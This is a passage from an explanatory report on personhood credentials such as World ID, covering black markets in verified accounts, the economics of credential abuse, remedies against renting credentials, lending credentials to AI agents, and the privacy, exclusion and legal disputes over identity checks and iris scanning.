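The trade continued after the launch. In August 2024 Singapore police arrested five people over the buying and selling of accounts and tokens, and seized more than 200 mobile phones. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024), three of the men had allegedly recruited people to sign up and then taken over their accounts for cash. By 9 September the police were investigating seven people, a minister told parliament (The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024)). The company told DL News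 that it was not under investigation and had no connection with the suspects.

More recent evidence is limited. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reported that the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT had again warned of a black market in verified accounts. This is one critic's warning, and it doesn't show how many accounts people sell or for how much.

### When buying pays

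A critic in Blockworks' *Worldcoin isn't as bad as it sounds* concluded that anyone with more than $30 to spare could have more than one digital identity. This is a serious objection if the aim is to allow exactly one identity per person, but less so if the aim is only to make abuse unprofitable.

The table below applies published prices to the spammer and the ticket tout from the earlier entry-fee example. The spammer makes 10 cents per account and the tout makes $200, and each wants thirty accounts.

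| What the abuser buys | Published price | Cost of thirty | Spammer's result | Tout's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK phone verification | $0.10 | $3 | Breaks even | $5,997 profit |
| US phone verification | $0.26 | $8 | $5 loss | $5,992 profit |
| Japanese phone verification | $4.93 | $148 | $145 loss | $5,852 profit |
| World ID, lowest price reported in 2023 | $30 | $900 | $897 loss | $5,100 profit |

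A World ID requirement would ruin the spammer but hardly affect the tout. It would still have a big advantage over a $30 entry fee, because honest fans with a World ID would pay nothing. The tout would also have to find thirty people willing to sell their World IDs, which is feasible. Someone who wanted 100,000 accounts would need an organisation to recruit the sellers and would be more likely to attract police attention.

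The comparison makes the credential look better than it is in one respect, because it assumes that the buyer uses each one on a single website. A World ID works at many services, and none of them can tell the others about a ban. If a credential costs *p* and earns *v* at each of *s* services before they ban it, buying is profitable when *s* × *v* exceeds *p*. At a price of $30, an abuser who uses one service has to earn more than $30 there, but one who uses sixty needs just over 50 cents from each.

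One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, according to Anton Dek, a co-leader of the Cambridge study. Vendors recover the card's cost by selling verifications for popular apps such as Facebook, then profit from the rest. Other reusable credentials could be sold the same way, so a small forum can't assume it is safe just because an account there is worth less than a credential costs.

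Better cryptography or iris scanners would do little to raise the price of a credential that its owner is willing to sell. That price depends on what the owner will accept, and $30 is often worth much more to people in poorer countries, where World recruited most of its early members.

### Making credentials harder to transfer

The simplest remedy is to make credentials expire sooner. Someone who pays $30 for a credential that lasts a year needs to earn only $2.50 a month from it to break even, but has to earn the full $30 in a month if it expires after a month. Sellers might charge less for the shorter credential, though they would also have to cooperate every month. Honest holders would also have to renew twelve times a year instead of once, which may be tolerable on a phone, but not if each renewal involves a trip to a scanner.

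A more targeted approach is to let the original owner take the credential back. World said in 2023 that people could reclaim their World ID with a second iris scan, which should deter sales because a buyer can't trust the seller not to do so. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler and colleagues argue that theft is also less attractive if the thief expects to lose the credential soon. This remedy seems underrated, but it works less well if the seller has no reason to return for a second scan, or if the buyer needs the credential for only a few hours, such as during a ticket sale.

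Services can also check that the person using a credential is the one who enrolled. World began a trial of its selfie check in September 2024 (Haig, *Worldcoin Pilots 'Face Auth' Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*). It has since added a way for services to confirm that the same verified person is still present during a longer session (Biometric Update, *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*).

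A face check protects much better against theft than against rental, because a victim won't help the thief but a paid lender might take the check when asked. The renter then has to pay for the lender's time too. Frequent checks could make rental too expensive for low-value spam, but every honest user would also have to take them. World lets each service choose which check to use, and according to the white paper copied by World DAO, the options differ in both assurance and friction. A shop that worries about losing customers will tend to choose an easier check.

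Binding a credential to a device avoids repeated selfies. Okta recommends passkeys, which are login keys that can be tied to a particular phone or computer. It says it has not seen them in any of the sign-up fraud campaigns it follows, though it accepts that a determined person could still create an account. But Okta sells passkey support, and abusers may have had little need for passkeys where services don't require them. Device binding also makes losing a phone more serious. Microsoft lets holders of its digital ID copy it to another device with an 11-word passphrase, so the ID isn't really bound to one device. Microsoft relies on a face check to stop anyone else from using a stolen ID.

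Penalties could deter some lenders. The Singapore police warned the public that anyone who gives away or sells a Worldcoin account will be liable if somebody else uses it for crime. But the people arrested were alleged traders, and the offence was running a payment service without a licence, which carries up to three years in prison. Punishing ordinary lenders would be harder because a personhood credential hides its holder's identity, so a service that detects a rented one can't identify the lender. Some lenders will also be poor people who didn't understand what they were selling.

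Finally, a service can raise the price of each account or purchase for people who buy credentials by allowing fewer per credential. If a $30 credential allows three accounts, each costs $10, but under a limit of one, the account costs $30. The lower limit also restricts honest people who want separate accounts for work and private life, and it doesn't stop a buyer from using one credential on many services.

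### Lending to one's own agent

A ban on all sharing would also stop people from lending credentials to their own agents, which many services want to allow. World's AgentKit, for example, lets people do this with their World ID.

Forbidding this kind of lending may even weaken control. Karp's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* gives the example of someone who is allowed to read and change a database and wants a program they don't fully trust to read it. If the system doesn't let them pass on only the right to read, they may give the program their own login. The program can then change the data too, and the records no longer show who did what. Karp would ask people to follow a policy on delegation, let them explain exceptions, and log those exceptions instead of blocking them.

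This argument is convincing for staff in a company, who mostly want to follow the rules and whose employer can read the logs. The operator of a public website may see that a credential's holder has authorised an agent, but not whether the agent is shopping for the holder or for a stranger who paid the holder. The most practical rule is probably to let people lend credentials to declared agents, count everything those agents do towards the holder's limit, and ask for a fresh face check only when a lot is at stake. A rented credential would then give the renter one person's allowance, which the lender could no longer use.

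### Prices before and after a new rule

The disagreement is partly about numbers that researchers could collect. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, which supply phone verifications in bulk. The Cambridge team says its index can track the law's effect. If British prices for verifications rise well above 10 cents while prices in similar countries stay flat, the law has probably made fake accounts more expensive.

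A successful ban should raise the price of verifications and shrink the stock on offer. Price alone could mislead, because it also rises when demand grows, as before an election. Researchers would also need to watch other countries. By September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications, but vendors in Russia were still selling verifications from other countries.

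Nobody seems to publish a similar price series for World IDs or for accounts that have passed a passport check. One would be most useful if it started several months before a large service began to require such a credential. If the price then rose from $30 to several hundred dollars as demand grew, supporters could fairly say that willing sellers are scarce. If it stayed near $30 while sales multiplied, the credential would stop cheap spam but not ticket touts. The service could also compare how often it bans accounts with and without the credential, which would show whether abusers are buying credentials.

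## What the checks cost in privacy and access

Most ways of making a credential harder to rent also burden its honest holders, who may have to scan their faces again, carry a particular phone or keep fewer accounts. Opponents of mandatory identity checks think that services and governments already ask for too much.

Recent statements by digital-rights groups are mostly about age checks, which some governments now require, rather than AI agents. Much of the argument applies to both, because a site may ask for the same passport or selfie to check that a visitor is an adult or that the visitor is a person. The legal argument applies less well to checks for AI agents, because in the United States the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government. It can defeat a law that forces sites to check visitors, but not a private forum's decision to check them.

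### The case against identity gates

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, makes the broadest case, opposing every law that makes age checks compulsory because such a law "enables government censorship and burdens access to online speech" (EFF, 2026). A shop assistant who glances at a driving licence keeps no copy. EFF points out that the internet has no equivalent of that quick look, and that uploading a document may create a lasting record of the visit.

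Anonymity matters most to people whom someone is trying to find. Techdirt's *10 (Not So) Hidden Dangers of Age Verification* gives the example of domestic abuse survivors hiding from their abusers, and warns of "an internet where anonymity is a thing of the past". Adler and colleagues, who support personhood credentials, also write in *Personhood Credentials* that anonymity lets people under oppressive regimes state their opinions without fear of retribution. For a dissident, even a small chance of a leak may outweigh any benefit from a forum with fewer bots. A service can't easily exempt such people, because it would first have to identify them.

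In October 2025, the chat platform Discord reported that hackers had stolen around 70,000 identity documents, according to This Week in Security's *Papers, please*. The documents' owners had contacted customer support to appeal a decision about their age. Companies can promise to delete documents, but EFF objects that users cannot verify that they did.

*Online Age Verification Is Not the Same as Flashing Your ID* (Woodhull Freedom Foundation, 2024) lists breaches that include the theft of over 200 million records about Pornhub's premium users and the 2015 attack on Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs. The list is weaker evidence against identity checks than it looks, because the harm came from records of what people had done on the sites, which a site can collect without checking passports. But a passport check would make such records more dangerous by attaching a reliable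 name to them.

Identity checks also exclude some people. Techdirt reports that 43% of transgender Americans lack documents with the right name or gender, so a document check may force them to either out themselves or stay off the service. People with no official documents can't pass the check at all.

EFF overstates its case when it argues that every method of checking age demands information that "links their offline identity to their online activity" (EFF's general page on the subject). Sending a passport to a website does create that link, but a well-designed anonymous credential avoids it. Academics quoted by This Week in Security warn that a "private" system is completely exposed if hackers breach its central authority or a court subpoenas it. But in the design that Adler and colleagues sketch, a breach would reveal who had enrolled, which some people would have good reason to fear,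 but not which accounts they had opened.

### What each proposal reveals

The table assumes that each measure works as its designers intend. The last column lists people a service might turn away even though they have done nothing wrong. Device checks have their own row because several of the proposals can rely on them.

| Measure | What it reveals | To whom | Can others link separate uses? | Who may be shut out |
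|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | That the visitor passed, and sometimes video of a hand | The site and the CAPTCHA's provider | Not from the answer alone | People with poor sight or unsteady hands |
| Behavioural detection | Browser traits, typing and scrolling | The site and the detection company | Often, through the fingerprint | People with unusual browsers or assistive software |
| Signed agent requests | The company running the agent | The site | Yes for the company, usually not for each user | Small operators, and tools that need to stay anonymous |
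| Account tied to a known person | An email address or name, and often a means of payment | The service and the company that vouches | Yes, by the company that vouches | People without a suitable account or card |
| Personhood credential | A passport or iris at enrolment, then only that the holder is one person | The issuer at enrolment, the service afterwards | Within one service, but not across services | People who can't or won't enrol |
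| Anonymous rate limit | That the visitor passed some earlier check | The site, while the attester sees the check itself | Not from the token | People who fail every check the site accepts |
| Identity check by a compute or model provider | A legal name and a document | The provider, and a court if it orders disclosure | Yes, by the provider | People without suitable documents |
| Device check | That a phone has approved hardware or software | The company that checks it, and perhaps the site | Depends on the design | People with old phones or modified software |

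Behavioural detection can be used to track people, even though nobody has to show a document. The browser traits that help a site recognise an agent also help it recognise a returning person, and Cloudflare acknowledges that a server can use the same information for personalised advertising. Visitors who delete their cookies can still have the same fingerprint the next day. If someone hiding from an abuser opens a new account under a new name, a company that saw both accounts might still connect them. She also has no chance to refuse, as she could if her browser showed her a request for a token.

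When model providers check customers' identities, the website learns nothing extra about the customer. But a company that hosts agents may hold a customer's legal name alongside a log of what that person's agent did on every site, which is more information than any of the other proposals puts in one place.

Having a specialist do the check keeps the document away from the AI company but moves the risk to the specialist. Yoti, which checks ages for Anthropic, stopped offering its separate Digital ID app to new users in Spain on 10 September 2026, after the Spanish regulator fined it €950,000 over biometric data. According to *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026), existing users keep the app without updates, and a successful appeal could bring it back.

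### People with the wrong phone

A device check doesn't need a name, so it protects privacy better than a passport check, but it disadvantages people whose devices don't qualify. Google began requiring recent Play Services software to pass reCAPTCHA on Android phones. In *Google is tying reCAPTCHA to Google Play Services*, Holwerda (2026) objected that an ordinary website's puzzle now pushed people towards versions of Android that Google approves. Holwerda wants to use neither Android nor Apple's system, but complains that "nobody is leaving me any choice".

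Many of the people affected have probably removed Google's software because they care about privacy. They can't easily switch to other websites, because so many use reCAPTCHA.

Holwerda proposes that governments treat identity services, payments and popular messaging platforms as vital infrastructure, and require them to publish interfaces so that anyone could build an alternative app. This would help people whose bank supports only two kinds of phone, but it wouldn't by itself stop a website from refusing an unfamiliar device.

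Cloudflare warns that stricter device checks would exclude more people. If a site accepted only devices whose hardware can prove they are genuine, owners of older devices would lose access, including people who can't afford to replace them. Requiring an Apple or Google account would exclude people on less common platforms.

### Rulings on World's iris scans

The most detailed rulings on what an issuer may collect concern World's iris scans. They differ in legal force, and one was still under appeal when last reported.

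| Place | Decision | Latest reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bavaria, Germany | December 2024: delete iris data, obtain explicit consent and let people have their data erased | World appealed, and the case was pending in July 2025 |
| Kenya | May 2025: the High Court found the collection unlawful and ordered deletion | The regulator confirmed the deletion in January 2026 |
| Colombia | October 2025: close all operations that process personal data and delete what they collected | Final since June 2026, with no further appeal |
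| Spain | February 2026: a warning that planned scans might break the law | World postponed its relaunch |

Consent was central in Kenya and Colombia because World had rewarded people for iris scans. Kenya's High Court was concerned that the reward, 25 tokens worth roughly 8,000 shillings, had coerced people, and it found that the company hadn't properly assessed the privacy risks (Nairobi Law Monthly's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ iris data after High Court ruling* (2026)). Colombia's regulator held that consent "cannot be conditioned on economic incentives that affect a person's will" (Moss's *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation* (2026)).

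World has since moved away from paying people in its own currency. It told the Spanish regulator in January that it would try offering benefits such as digital subscriptions instead. A free subscription is also an economic incentive, so this might not satisfy a regulator that took the Colombian view.

A second dispute is whether an iris code, the string of numbers the Orb computes from an eye, is personal data. World told the Bavarian authority that it isn't, because no name is attached and the system only establishes that somebody is a unique person. Since May 2024, World has also split each code among several parties so that none holds all of it. In its decision (BayLDA, 2025), the authority reprimanded World for storing the codes as plain text until May 2024 and ordered it to delete the split pieces as well.

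In response to World's argument, Colombia's regulator held that encrypting or splitting the codes is a legitimate safeguard, but that the data aren't anonymous if the system can still single out an individual. This objection is difficult for World because its system can refuse a second enrolment only if it recognises the iris from the first. Lucía Camacho argues in Derechos Digitales' *The iris business in Latin America* (2026) that technology companies turn personal data into other kinds of information partly to escape regulators. World's representative Damien Kieran told Euronews (2024) that the company no longer stores iris codes as it once did, and that without a clear legal definition of anonymisation "we lose perhaps our most powerful tool" for protecting privacy.

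The Bavarian order to let people erase their data makes it harder for any issuer to limit people to one credential. If a ticket site bans a tout, he can ask the issuer to delete his iris record. The issuer can then no longer tell that he has enrolled before, so he can get a new credential and a new code at the ticket site. World told the authority that it already accepted significant costs by letting people cancel their World ID and have their iris codes erased, and that having to rely on consent would defeat the system's purpose.

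Erasing a record should weaken the checks only to a limited extent if the old credential stops working at the same time. The tout would then have one valid credential at a time and would have to visit an Orb again to get a new one. He might do that several times a year, but he is unlikely to do it a thousand times. Erasure would weaken permanent bans more than it would weaken limits on simultaneous accounts.

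World had paused operations in Germany by July 2025 to update its Orbs, although its appeal didn't oblige it to stop, according to Biometric Update's *World pauses German operations for Orb update amid regulatory faceoff*. Spain and Portugal suspended World in 2024 after complaints that it was scanning minors, and it returned to Portugal in 2025 (DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*).

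When World planned to reopen in Barcelona, Spain's data protection authority asked whether it needed to use irises. AEPD (2026) wrote that a company must choose the least burdensome of several equally effective measures and must consider methods that don't use the body. It also said that identification affects more people than a well-designed local check, such as comparing a face with one stored record, and needs a much stronger justification. World uses local checks when it later verifies faces, but establishing that each person is unique seems to require something closer to identification. The AEPD warned only of a possible breach, but World postponed the opening (MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026)).

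These decisions don't make personhood credentials illegal. An issuer that relied on passports would avoid the dispute over irises, but it would exclude people without passports and still need a lawful way to keep track of who had enrolled.

### Whether one proof leads to more demands

Even a credential that reveals almost nothing could make the internet less open if sites demanded it everywhere. Cloudflare, which builds such systems, concedes the risk: "Infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties." A token that now shows that someone solved a CAPTCHA could later show that they own an approved device, because both proofs can use much the same technology.

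Convenience could drive this without any bad intent. Suppose that fake accounts cost a shop 3% of its revenue. A passport check that drove away 20% of its customers would not be worthwhile, but an anonymous proof that took one tap and drove away 1% would be. Every shop in the same position might reason the same way and turn away much the same 1%. Those people could not go to another shop if every shop used the same check.

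A voluntary credential can also become hard to refuse. Adler and colleagues expect agents without one to look suspicious once trustworthy owners routinely verify their agents, and the same reasoning applies to people. Suppose a site has 1,000 honest visitors and 50 abusive ones, and that no abuser holds a credential. If 100 honest visitors hold one, abusers make up about 5% of those without, but if 950 do, abusers make up half. The site then has a reason to treat the remaining 50 honest visitors as likely abusers, even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

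On the evidence so far, the range of possible proofs is growing. Privacy Pass began as a way to avoid repeated CAPTCHAs, and four years later Apple's version relied on the device's own attestation. World began with proof of uniqueness and now has tools for banks, as Singal reported in October. A month earlier, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) described software for proving a person's age and other facts about them from a phone.

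None of this shows that anonymous proofs cause wider demands. Legislators have required age checks without waiting for a private method, and some American state laws accept evidence from mortgage, education or employment records, according to Lawfare. New proofs may therefore respond to demands that already exist. EFF worries that this makes the demands harder to reverse. It says that once people accept face scans as a condition of lawful speech, they have crossed "a threshold that's difficult to walk back".

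### Gates that exist already

Cloudflare argues that refusing to build anonymous proofs wouldn't keep the web open. Platforms increasingly ask users to identify themselves, and many sites block shared proxies, which hide their users' IP addresses. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Cloudflare expects more sites to require an account before showing anything if they can't control automated visitors another way, which would end arrangements such as three free articles a month.

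On this view, sites will screen visitors with or without anonymous proofs. Without them, a site may tell visitors to switch off their VPN, try a different browser or link an account, and it will keep collecting fingerprints in the background. A proof at least shows people what information the site is requesting, and a browser could refuse excessive requests on their behalf. Adler and colleagues add that doing nothing may exclude people too. If people can't tell strangers from AI systems, they may start to distrust all strangers, which could hurt some groups more than others.

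This is a good argument for replacing a passport check with an anonymous proof, but a much weaker one for adding one to a gardening forum that has never asked its visitors for anything. EFF answers that even zero-knowledge proofs can't solve the underlying problem. That is clearly right about exclusion, since hiding a document's contents doesn't help someone who has no document. EFF (2026) also argues that the Texas decision doesn't approve age gates for speech that is legal for minors as well as adults.

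Cloudflare proposes that a method is acceptable if anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. This test clearly rules out a web that accepts only phones approved by Apple or Google. A CAPTCHA that runs in any browser passes, and so does the signing protocol for agents, because anyone with a domain name can publish a key. Behavioural detection is less clear, because a home-made browser may be allowed in principle but look so unusual that detectors keep blocking it.

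The test protects people with unusual devices better than people in unusual circumstances. Someone could build their own computer and write their own browser, then be unable to open an account because they have no passport or bank card. A fuller test would also cover whether people without identity papers, a recent phone or steady hands could open one. It would also help if someone other than the companies selling these systems decided when a method had failed.

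### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Researchers could test whether anonymous proofs lead websites to demand more from visitors. They could visit the same few thousand sites every year and record what each requires before it lets someone read a page or open an account. The results would make Cloudflare's argument look much stronger if the proofs mostly replaced passport uploads and phone numbers, or EFF's if they mostly appeared on sites that used to ask for nothing.

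Researchers could also measure exclusion by having a large service assign different checks to sign-ups at random and count how many people gave up at each one, as Searles and colleagues did on a small scale for CAPTCHAs. They couldn't tell from the service's logs who those people were, so they would also have to recruit people with old phones, disabilities or no identity documents and watch them try the checks. Researchers also lack figures on how many identity documents companies hold and for how long, so they can't use lists of breaches to estimate how likely any one document is to be stolen.

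Both sides of the dispute over iris codes agree that World's system must detect when someone enrols a second time. They disagree about whether this makes the codes personal data, a legal question for courts and legislators to decide.

Even perfect data would not settle other disagreements. Some people think an adult should be free to sell an iris scan for $50, and others think that nobody who needs the $50 is really free to refuse. People also differ on how much fraud a society should tolerate to protect anonymous speech. Suppose everyone accepted that a credential would remove 90% of a forum's fake accounts and shut out 2% of its honest members. A moderator who spends every evening deleting spam might gladly accept that, while a member in hiding who couldn't safely enrol would not.
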